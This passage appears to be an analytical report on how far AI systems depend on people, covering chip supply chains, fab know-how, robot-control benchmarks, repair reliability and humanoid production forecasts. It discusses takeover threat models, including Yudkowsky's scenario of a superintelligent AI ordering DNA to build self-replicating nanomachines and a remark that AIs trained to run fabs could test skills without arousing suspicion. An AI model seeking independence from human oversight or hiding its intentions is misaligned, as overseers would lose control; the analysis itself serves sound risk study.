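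In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain why chips usually come first on lists of parts to import. Chips weigh almost nothing, but the equipment to make them weighs tons. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1 for a machine of several tons, so it makes sense for a Moon base to import its chips. This would be a serious gap for self-sufficient AI, because a group of machines could produce 99.9% of its own mass and still be unable to replace the chips that its AI systems run on.

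Freitas and Merkle also argue that full closure must be possible because the factories of the United States, taken together, can produce more factories. That is good evidence for matter and energy closure over a whole economy, but much weaker evidence for information closure, because people run those factories. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that information closure is possible too, but a virus copies itself onto computers that people build and power. Their best example of a single site is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which they credit with nearly complete closure in making cars from ore, coal and rubber. But the complex did not make copies of itself, and Ford's Brazilian plantations never supplied much rubber.

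No country can make advanced chips today without relying on others. Accenture's *Semiconductor Value Chain Report*, which predates the US CHIPS Act of 2022, put China at about 60% of world demand for chips and 13% of supply. China, the United States and the European Union were all seeking more independence. Countries specialise partly because trade is cheaper, so their dependence suggests that making everything alone would be expensive, but it doesn't prove that one country, or one group of machines, could never do it.

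### What one missing part does

Suppose that machines can make every part of a robot except four, such as its processor and three sensors. A stock of one million of these parts would be enough to build 250,000 robots, and building faster would only use up the stock sooner. Starting from 1,000 robots, a fleet that doubled every year would run out of parts after about eight years, or after about four if it doubled every six months.

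A smaller fleet would last longer. If each robot works for five years, a steady fleet of 50,000 needs 10,000 replacements a year, which use 40,000 of the scarce parts. Building the first fleet takes 200,000 parts, and the other 800,000 would keep it going for 20 years. If the machines could also reuse 90% of the scarce parts from worn-out robots, the same stock would eventually be enough to build 250,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5 million robots, though never more than 250,000 at once.

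*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, has a similar rule for materials. With stocks held constant and no imports, a settlement has to recycle at least

c = 1 − P / (N × q)

of an essential material, where N is the number of residents, q is how much of the material each one uses, and P is local production. For instance, 1,000 robots that each used 10 kilograms of copper a year would need to recycle 80% of it if the machines could mine 2,000 kilograms. Perfect recycling is unnecessary as long as mining covers the losses. But recycling a burnt-out chip recovers only its materials, and a fab still has to make the new chip.

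The paper also warns that if a settlement goes without deliveries for a time and doesn't replace what it uses, it has shown only that it can last that long. The same applies to the Natick servers, which ran for two years without any new parts.

Closure can grow in stages. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, propose starting on the Moon with equipment that can make only some of its own parts and that people operate remotely. Their model suggests that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, could be enough to reach full closure. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems, and argues that their dependence on people could fall as they closed one gap after another. It gives a timescale of several decades to a century for a machine economy in space, partly because high-precision supply chains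 are hard to close. On Earth, AI systems would start with working factories, which should make closure easier.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

AI systems that owned the factories would also need to know how to run them. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could well take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

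There is little direct evidence on how long such a restart takes. In one case, REC Silicon closed its polysilicon plant in Moses Lake, Washington, in 2019. Bernreuter Research's *REC Silicon mothballs polysilicon plant in Moses Lake as expected* (2019) reported that the company laid off about 100 of its 150 employees and kept the rest to maintain the site. The company reopened the plant in 2024 but closed it again at the end of the year. According to pv magazine's *REC Silicon shuts down polysilicon operations in Moses Lake* (2025), it could not reduce some key impurities and had failed a customer's quality test.

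This apparent loss of know-how may have another explanation. In PV Tech's *Eyebrows raised over REC Silicon Moses Lake shutdown*, the analyst Johannes Bernreuter said he couldn't tell how far the trouble came from four and a half years of idle equipment or from newly added machinery. Bernreuter Research's *How Hanwha sabotaged REC Silicon's granular-polysilicon plant* reports a third explanation from an investor, Water Street, which claims that the customer, Hanwha, made the plant fail the test to get out of a ten-year contract. Making silicon for solar panels, as this plant did, is also far simpler than making chips.

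TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona is probably a better guide. TSMC postponed production there from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled in installing the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The factory now makes advanced chips. Know-how can therefore move across the world in a few years when the people who have it are there to teach, but in Lee's thought experiment those people are gone.

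Cotra's first reply is that AI systems will already have learned the work, because companies will find it profitable to train them on what the Taiwanese engineers do. She expects this training to use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is rewarded for good results. Companies have a reason to want this, since McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* projects that the American chip industry could be short of 59,000 to 146,000 engineers and technicians by 2029. Lee agreed that companies will push for this kind of automation.

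Clara Collier, who moderated their discussion, pointed out that chips depend on thousands of components from further up the supply chain, whose makers have less reason to train an AI system for each job. A supplier with fifty workers would save little by automating their jobs, but a fab might stop without its product. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will handle these many specialized tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Her first reply therefore depends on robots that don't yet exist.

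Her other reply is that future AI systems may learn much faster. They would read the textbooks for an unfamiliar job, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error. This could shorten Lee's decades considerably, but experiments in a fab take time. If a full production run takes three months, a team that needs the result of one run before planning the next will take five years to make twenty attempts. Fabs can run many variations in parallel and test some steps separately in days. Better reasoning would also reduce the number of attempts, but each wafer would still take about as long to go through the factory.

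AI Impacts adds that an AI system could not be sure of its skills until it had tested them, and that people would more easily notice an AI making chips than one hiding its intentions. One reader replied that the post overlooks obvious ways an AI could get around these difficulties. Cotra's first reply suggests, for example, that AI systems trained by companies to run fabs could test their skills openly, as part of the job, without giving anyone a reason to be suspicious.

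The blogger dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, goes further than Lee and claims that no AI could design its way around the EUV monopoly, the cost of fabs ($20 to $40 billion each) and the industry's tacit knowledge. This claim seems too strong. Older lithography machines, which Nikon and Canon also make, can produce slower chips that use more electricity for the same work. AI systems that only had to survive could make do with those chips, but they would still need pure silicon, a working fab and the knowledge to run it.

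### How many people today's AI systems need

Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain the current AI population is not based on a calculation, and nobody has published a detailed count. The available figures cover small parts of the total. McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) estimates that the new American fabs announced for 2020 to 2029 need about 107,000 full-time workers. Not all of these fabs will make AI chips. Such figures can also leave out suppliers. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) notes this omission in one widely used industry estimate.

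Cotra wants a map of the supply chain, starting with questions such as how automated TSMC is. The map would have to distinguish the amount of labour that goes into AI today from the smallest number of people needed to keep AI systems running and multiplying. Economists can estimate the first from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

If a copper mine with 1,000 workers sells 1% of its copper to data centre builders, an input-output table attributes ten of those workers to AI. But the mine can't run with ten people, because even a small output needs drivers, electricians and someone to maintain the crusher. If the minimum crew is 200, AI systems that rely on this mine depend on 200 people. If those systems could use copper from another mine, or reuse old copper, they might not depend on any of the 200. Lee's example of the Chilean mine, where robots can't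 do the last 1% of the job, is also about a minimum crew.

A useful map of the supply chain would record, for each job, how many people do it and where, how soon output would fall without them, and how long a replacement would take to learn the work. It would also show which suppliers could replace each other. Cotra asks how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems, and the answer depends on these reserves of workers and suppliers.

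The count also depends on how far it extends. Engineers need food, housing and doctors, so a count of everyone who sustains AI systems today includes some farmers and nurses. Because robots need none of these, replacing an engineer with a robot would also remove part of a farmer's job from the count, and the total could fall faster than the number of automated jobs suggests. Cotra wants to track the total over time, partly because it could help governments judge how much AI systems still depend on people.

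### Machines that need no chip industry

Living cells build copies of themselves from common elements without a chip factory, and some writers think AI systems could design machines that do the same. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from elements such as carbon and oxygen. She imagines AI systems first directing people and robots in biology laboratories to develop these machines.

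Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposes a faster version. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes his scenario, in which a superintelligent AI would work out which proteins it needed and order matching DNA from a laboratory. The proteins would lead to tiny robots that build things atom by atom, including more robots. Making the DNA might take weeks, and the first robots might copy themselves within days.

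Freitas and Merkle argue that such machines would avoid a problem with chip equipment, which weighs far more than what it makes. Their example is a molecular arm designed by the engineer Eric Drexler, which has about 4 million atoms in some 50 parts and is only about 50 times as heavy as one of those parts. If it placed a million atoms a second, it could assemble its own mass in four seconds. Nobody has built the arm, and the calculation assumes that something else supplies it with suitable molecules and instructions.

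Biologists have built far more limited systems. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with 473 genes, but the researchers had to put the artificial genome into an existing cell. In 2021 an American team showed that small clusters of frog cells could push loose cells together into new clusters, which then did the same for a few generations. The scientists supplied the loose cells, so the clusters, like von Neumann's machine, were surrounded by the parts they needed. Neither system can run a large AI model. Biological machines could perhaps replace robots before they replace chips, in which case AI systems would still need fabs.

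Cotra and Lee disagree about this route because they disagree about how fast a very intelligent AI could invent new technology. Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability. Lee compares the task to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near making a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. He suspects that a self-healing body may need an equally different technology. Greater intelligence should help a great deal if good designs come mainly from calculation, but less if they come from years of failed experiments.

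*AI-kills-everyone scenarios* attributes some of the scepticism to many people considering both superintelligence and molecular machines unlikely, and the combination more unlikely still. If each had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 4%. With the same 20% chances, the true figure would probably be higher, because a superintelligent AI would make molecular machines more likely. The post sets molecular machines aside and considers ordinary robots that build more robots. Its guess, given without a calculation, is that this could take about a year, and it names chip fabs as the main difficulty.

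## How well AI systems can control robots

To replace a failed pump in a data centre, a robot has to turn a short request into thousands of motor movements. Companies such as Google and Figure divide this work among several programs. One plans the job, another chooses the movements, and a controller drives the motors.

### From an instruction to a movement

The planner is a language model that can also process images. Given a request and pictures from the robot's cameras, it writes a series of short steps in ordinary words. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), a technical report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses suitable clothes, and issues steps such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". It also checks the camera images to judge when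 one step is finished and the next can start.

Some planners can also output positions. In an example from Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, a developer asks where the tap and the rice cooker are in a photo of a kitchen. For each object, the model returns two numbers between 0 and 1,000 that mark its place in the photo. The robot's depth sensors can then convert each point into a location in the room.

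A robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on many robots and tasks, then turns one step of the plan and the latest camera images into a movement. The Gemini model can first break the step into pieces that last a few seconds, such as lifting the jacket out of the wardrobe, and then into motions such as closing the gripper. The final output is a set of numbers. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), a study that used two robot arms with human-sized hands, these are a target position and angle for the end of each arm and a target for each of the 22 joints in each hand.

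The controller compares these targets with the joints' measured positions and adjusts the motors, typically hundreds of times a second or more. On a walking robot, the controller must also keep the robot from falling. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes systems for Unitree's G1 humanoid in which one model directs the arms and hands while a separate controller handles the legs. A long reach shifts the robot's weight, so a good plan for the arm can still fail if the legs can't support the posture.

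Google's team counted each type of error in eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish. About 22% of the steps failed. The planner chose a wrong step or gave a wrong instruction in 9%, the foundation model failed to carry out the instruction in another 9%, and the system moved on too early or too late in 4%. When the team replaced the planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model without the special training for robots, planning errors rose to 25.5% and the total to 44.5%. The foundation model was unchanged, but its failures also rose, from 9% to 13%, perhaps because poorer instructions were harder to carry out.

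Delay causes further errors. Google's team found that models often took so long to judge whether a step had succeeded that the answer was out of date when it arrived. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google's newest system, runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command. Relying on the cloud also means that a network failure could disable the robots needed to repair the network. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* lists a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, which would avoid both problems.

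### Tests of planning and programming

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, evaluated language models as robot planners in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The robot was simple enough not to need a foundation model to carry out its movements. It had wheels, a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, and the language models steered it with ready-made commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "take a photo". The researchers divided the job of delivering butter to someone into five smaller tasks, added the complete delivery as a sixth, and ran each task five times per model.

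Three people who used the same commands through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance, averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. Each model made 30 attempts, and first and second place differed by only one, so the ranking means little. The gap between the models and the people is much too large to be due to chance.

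Many failures did not involve fine movement. In one task, the person had left the place marked on the map, and no model noticed and asked where they had gone. Grok 4 returned to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery, before anyone had confirmed taking the butter. When the researchers limited each move to four metres, the models repeatedly picked points in a straight line towards the goal, ignoring the walls. One model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge.

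On Butter-Bench, Google's specialised planner, Gemini ER 1.5, averaged 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's own results favoured the planner, but Google compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro. Google's tests also required robot arms to handle objects, while Butter-Bench relied more on reading maps and understanding people.

The Butter-Bench models all date from 2025, and later experiments with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, suggest that such scores can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day trial that August in which eight employees with little robotics experience programmed robot dogs. One team of four could use Claude and the other could not. Each team had to connect a computer to its robot, get data from the sensors, write a program to steer the robot, and then make it fetch a beach ball on its own.

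The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, because the other team believed incorrect information online and gave up on the easiest method. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. Only one team worked with Claude and one without, so some of the difference could be due to the people on each team.

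In the follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and each move to a new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Claude Opus 4.1, the model available in the first trial, could not do the programming alone.

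Most of that time went to writing software, so the result doesn't show that Claude is 19 times better than people at moving a robot. Claude still could not fetch the ball. It positioned the robot behind the ball but knocked it with too little control. People using a handheld controller had nudged the ball home, and they could see it drift off course and correct the next push. Ilie and colleagues expect that current models could fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software, since a researcher with more robotics experience had already programmed a robot to do it.

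In the first trial, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking the other team's table, which was less than five metres away. The organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. A program that kept checking the sensors could have stopped the robot in time.

### Tests of complete robot systems

For *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google's team created 230 tasks for three kinds of robot, including a humanoid. They varied the lighting, objects and wording of the instructions, and alternated the competing models on the same robot so that no model would benefit from better equipment. Many of the results are progress scores, which give partial credit for unfinished tasks. On the eight long tasks, the full system often scored close to 80%, while the foundation model without a separate planner reached at most 44%. A robot that completes most of a repair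 may still leave the machine broken, so these scores probably overstate how useful the system would be for maintenance.

The same model could sometimes perform a skill on one robot after learning it only from a robot with a different shape. This would help AI systems that control several kinds of robots, because data from one robot could help train the rest. Google's method for transferring skills made less difference on the humanoid, perhaps because its body was so unlike those of the other robots.

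Success in unfamiliar places is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested robots in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in the training data. The company reports that the robots consistently succeeded at putting items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. Three homes is a small sample, though, and these tasks require less precision than fitting a bolt into a hole, since a plate can land almost anywhere in a sink.

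*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced a model that controls a humanoid's whole body. The results below come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Hands | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five fingers, on the Apollo humanoid | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
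| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two-fingered grippers, on a pair of fixed arms | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Put tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The light bulb results are especially relevant to repair, because replacing a part requires both removing the old one and installing the new one. The robot succeeded 92% of the time at removing a bulb but only 36% of the time at installing one. Installing is harder because a new bulb has to meet the socket's thread at the right angle, while an installed bulb is already lined up. If the two steps are independent, the robot would replace a bulb successfully only about a third of the time (0.92 × 0.36 = 0.33).

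The humanoid also had trouble with reach and balance. It picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, but from the floor only about half the time (Labellerr, *Gemini Robotics 2*). The new planner was 57.4% accurate in a test of judging how far a task had progressed. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) nevertheless calls the planner's understanding of video a "step change", so the earlier models were presumably worse.

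In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version of the model, intended to be more dexterous and reliable. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids took loose metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, with a success rate of 96%. In Google's laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, the model's success rate was 30 to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and it worked 20 to 30% faster.

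The pilot is the best evidence of useful work among these results because it took place in real factories. But the robots had several weeks of extra training, the task was repetitive, and the figures come from Google. The laboratory gains also started from a low base. Doubling the success rate for screwing in a light bulb would raise it to only 72%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no measurements to support it.

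Google's managers are more cautious. UA.News, which relays an Ars Technica article, reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said that developers must choose between the highest accuracy on particular tasks and the ability to do many different tasks. AI systems that maintained their own hardware would need both.

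### Why small error rates matter

A robot that succeeds 96% of the time at one step may almost never finish a long job. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is

P = p^n

A robot that completes each step of a 100-step job with 99% reliability has a 37% chance of completing the whole job (0.99^100). At 96% reliability, the chance is less than 2%. Reducing errors from one step in 100 to one in 1,000 raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%.

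Robots can often try again, which helps a great deal. Let r be the probability that the robot notices a failed step and can still put it right, and suppose it gets one more attempt. The step then succeeds with probability

s = p + (1 − p) × r × p

With p = 0.96 and r = 1, s is 0.9984, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from under 2% to 85%. If the robot doesn't notice one failure in ten, or if one failure in ten does permanent damage, r falls to 0.9 and the chance drops to 58%. Judging whether a step has worked is therefore almost as important as doing it well. The model overestimates the benefit of retrying, because a robot that fails to grip an oddly placed part will often fail the same way again.

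The time between human interventions shows how much help a robot needs. A robot that completes each step correctly with probability p makes one error every 1 / (1 − p) steps on average. If each step takes 20 seconds and a person has to correct every error, someone would have to step in about every eight minutes at 96% reliability and about every five and a half hours at 99.9%. For robots to be self-sufficient, other machines would have to handle all of those interventions.

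Progress at high levels of reliability is hard to forecast. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee recalled that Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier. Predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very difficult.

### Whether control or hardware is the limit

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because the software that controls them is poor. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) goes further and says that hardware is not the bottleneck. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. If a machine can do skilled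 work when a person controls it, an AI system that controls it equally well should be able to do the same work.

He also argues that robots don't need hands as good as ours. Some amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Engineers could also mount tools directly on a robot's arm and redesign factories around machines. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people gave the world's machines bigger knobs.

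Lee still doubts that current robot hands are good enough for everything. Human hands have many touch sensors, and picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Collier, their moderator, cited a similar argument by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot. As she summarised it, engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the touch signals people rely on, so they can't collect the data to train robots in human dexterity. She also mentioned a reply to Brooks, that robots could combine pressure sensors with other kinds, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for what their cameras miss.

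Recent results give some support to Cotra and Binder. Google tested Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 with the same type of five-fingered hand, just over three months apart, and reported large gains for the newer model, so better software must account for much of any improvement with these hands. The gains don't show that touch is unimportant, because the newer model's training included touch, using a dataset with 5,000 hours of robots handling objects, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). The 2026 study with human-sized hands used the same type of hand without its fingertip sensors, so hands like these may have abilities that the software doesn't yet use.

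Binder's examples of manipulators, submersibles and surgical robots are weaker evidence on durability, because people maintain these machines. Lee compares the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out.

Such a robot could still be part of a self-maintaining fleet, but only if the fleet can repair robots faster than they break down. If each robot works for T hours between breakdowns and another robot needs R hours to repair it, the fleet spends a share R / T of its working time on repairs. If robots work around the clock and break down once a week, T is 168, and a 20-hour repair would take up 12% of the fleet's time. If repairs took five times as long, the share would be 60%. If half of those slow repairs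 also failed and had to start again, it would be 119%, and the fleet would gradually break down even with unlimited spare parts.

Better control would reduce R, and sturdier bodies would increase T. Cotra and Lee could therefore both be right, Cotra that software limits robots today and Lee that robots wear out too quickly to maintain themselves. Skilled robots could tolerate weak motors if repairs were quick, but clumsy robots would need very durable bodies.

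One way to test whether control or hardware caused an AI system to fail at a task is to have a skilled person operate the same robot remotely. If the person succeeds, the robot's body is good enough for that task. Butter-Bench made this comparison and found that people did far better with the same robot and commands. In Project Fetch, people could also move the ball more precisely than the programs did. Both results suggest that control was the main limitation, but neither robot had hands. For jobs that depend on touch, a person's failure would be harder to interpret because the operator might be unable to feel what the robot was touching. Researchers could then compare the same robot's performance with its touch sensors on and off, after training it separately for each condition.

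A durability test needs to run longer and measure the working hours between breakdowns, the hours each repair takes, and the share of repairs that robots complete without help. Cotra would also like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining obstacle would be cost, which might fall as production grew.

### How repair differs from the usual tests

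Most of the tasks in these tests involve light objects in plain view, and a failed attempt has minor consequences. To replace a coolant pump, a robot would have to find the fault, cut the power, close the right valves, drain the pipe, undo the bolts, and lift out a heavy part without damaging the parts around it. It would then have to seat a new seal, tighten the bolts evenly, refill the system, let out the air, and check for leaks. Some parts would be behind others, and some bolts would be stuck.

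Sensing force matters more in repairs than in sorting brackets. A technician can often feel that a bolt has started on the wrong thread, while a camera may not show the problem until the thread is ruined. A robot can't undo that mistake by trying again, so r in the calculation above would be lower for repairs than for picking up brackets. A torque sensor in a power tool could detect some of these mistakes without a sensitive hand, which supports Binder's case for giving robots their own tools.

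Breakdowns are also harder to train for than production work. On an assembly line the same errors recur, so developers can prepare the robot for them, but a particular pump might fail once in several years, each time for a different reason. Weeks of extra training, like Google's before the Mercedes-Benz pilot, would be impractical for every rare repair, so a maintenance robot would need a high success rate on jobs it had never practised.

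Repair robots would also need the judgement that Butter-Bench found lacking. A robot that didn't wait for confirmation that the power was off could destroy the equipment or itself. Microsoft's work on data centre connectors, described earlier, covers some of the fine movements but not this whole sequence. In a better test, researchers would hide a fault in a pump of a type the robot had never handled, let the robot diagnose and repair the fault with ordinary tools, and record every time a person stepped in. They would then run the pump for a month to see whether the repair held.

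## How many robots can be built, and how fast

An AI system that maintained its own hardware would need many robots as well as good control over them. In a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly output has been doubling.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
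| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Humanoids have the shortest doubling time partly because production started from almost nothing. If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million of them in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider this projection speculative. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, because customers already use them for inspection and security.

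### Chinese output in 2026

China makes most of the world's humanoids, and its output seems to have grown at least as fast in 2026, though the exact number is uncertain. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reported that China shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, 97% of the world total. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) traces the number to a report by an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. The report did not include its method for counting shipments.

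The nearest official figure comes from Wei Wei, a director general at China's industry ministry, who said on 19 October that China's humanoid robot production had exceeded 40,000 "by the end of June" (Zhang Jiaqi, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026). This could mean output in the first half of 2026, or every humanoid China had made up to then. Wei also expected production to exceed 100,000 for the whole year, the same forecast another ministry official had given in July (China Daily, *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year*, 2026).

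The two readings imply different growth rates. Output was 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and if it had kept doubling every six months, it would have been about 21,000 in the first half of 2026. A half-year output of 40,000 would be nearly twice that. But if 40,000 is a running total, it includes the roughly 14,400 humanoids that China shipped in 2025, so output for the half-year was at most about 25,000, which is close to the trend.

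The ministry's forecast fits the higher reading better. To get from 40,000 to 100,000 by December, factories would have to make 1.5 times as many humanoids in the second half as in the first. Starting from 25,000, they would have to make three times as many.

Company filings are more precise but cover only part of the industry. According to China Economic Net, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids and, by the end of the year, had the capacity to make over 6,000 annually.

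### What a surge in demand could achieve

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that demand was almost unlimited and money was no obstacle. In their example, this "demand shock" comes at the end of 2027. They estimate yearly production at the end of 2030 in two ways.

Their first estimate uses earlier surges. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War sped it up to 2.8-fold. Soviet tank production went from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by between 1.4 and 2.2 times. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that production will have slowed to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, or about 2.5-fold a year, and will have reached 200,000 a year. If k is the boost from the shock, production three years later is

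200,000 × (2.5 × k)^3

This comes to about 9 million a year for k = 1.4 and 33 million for k = 2.2, close to the published range of 10 to 30 million.

The second estimate starts from parts and factories. Denain and Rivière divide the world's output of each part by the number one robot needs, and the part with the lowest result sets the ceiling. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that lower a motor's speed to increase the turning force in a robot's joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, mostly for joints that bear heavy loads. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid needs four. Each type therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

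Even that assumes that no other industry gets any reducers and that the robots are fairly simple. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Repair work may well require such hands, so the supply of reducers could limit a maintenance fleet sooner than a fleet that moves boxes.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips, though, because they need accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans, and could grow ten- to thirtyfold after a sudden surge in demand.

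Building a new factory also takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and usually two years or more in the West, so construction would take up much of 2028. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable after such a shock. They call 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

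Denain and Rivière's estimate of factory space is less certain. They calculate that 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility, and assume it will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 a year. At the higher rate, making 10 million a year would take about 12 times as much space. But car factories make about as many vehicles per square foot as Denain and Rivière assume for humanoids, so their assumption is reasonable for a mature industry.

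If China makes 100,000 humanoids in 2026, production will be a fifth of what the supply of reducers allows, and the estimate of 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 will look low. Reaching 5 to 10 million would still require reducer plants that nobody has built.

A fleet of that size could soon work as many hours as the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, sustain today's AI systems. A robot that worked 8,000 hours a year would match the hours of four full-time workers, so 10 million robots could match the hours of 40 million people. Factories making 5 to 10 million robots a year could build that many in one to two years. To replace those people, the robots would also need their skills, and they would have to run 22 hours a day, which would leave little time for repairs.

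### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion, and they leave robots that build robots for later analysis. Such robots might not speed up production much at first, because Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could assemble 10 million humanoids a year, and companies could probably find that many people. A shortage of workers would matter more once production had grown so much that the mines, power plants, parts factories and building sites that support it were also short of workers.

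Robots could then supply the missing labour, including the labour needed to make more robots, so production would compound as the robot workforce grew. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and get constant advice, as in Cotra's earpiece example. Forethought estimates that this guidance could double the output of individual workers, and that better-run companies could triple output again. Office workers moving into manual jobs could add another doubling. The combined gain would be roughly tenfold, and it would happen only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

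The threefold gain from better management seems too high. Forethought gets it by comparing top companies with the average. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts, Binder cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He estimates that AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. If better management added 17% instead of 200%, the first stage would raise output about fivefold.

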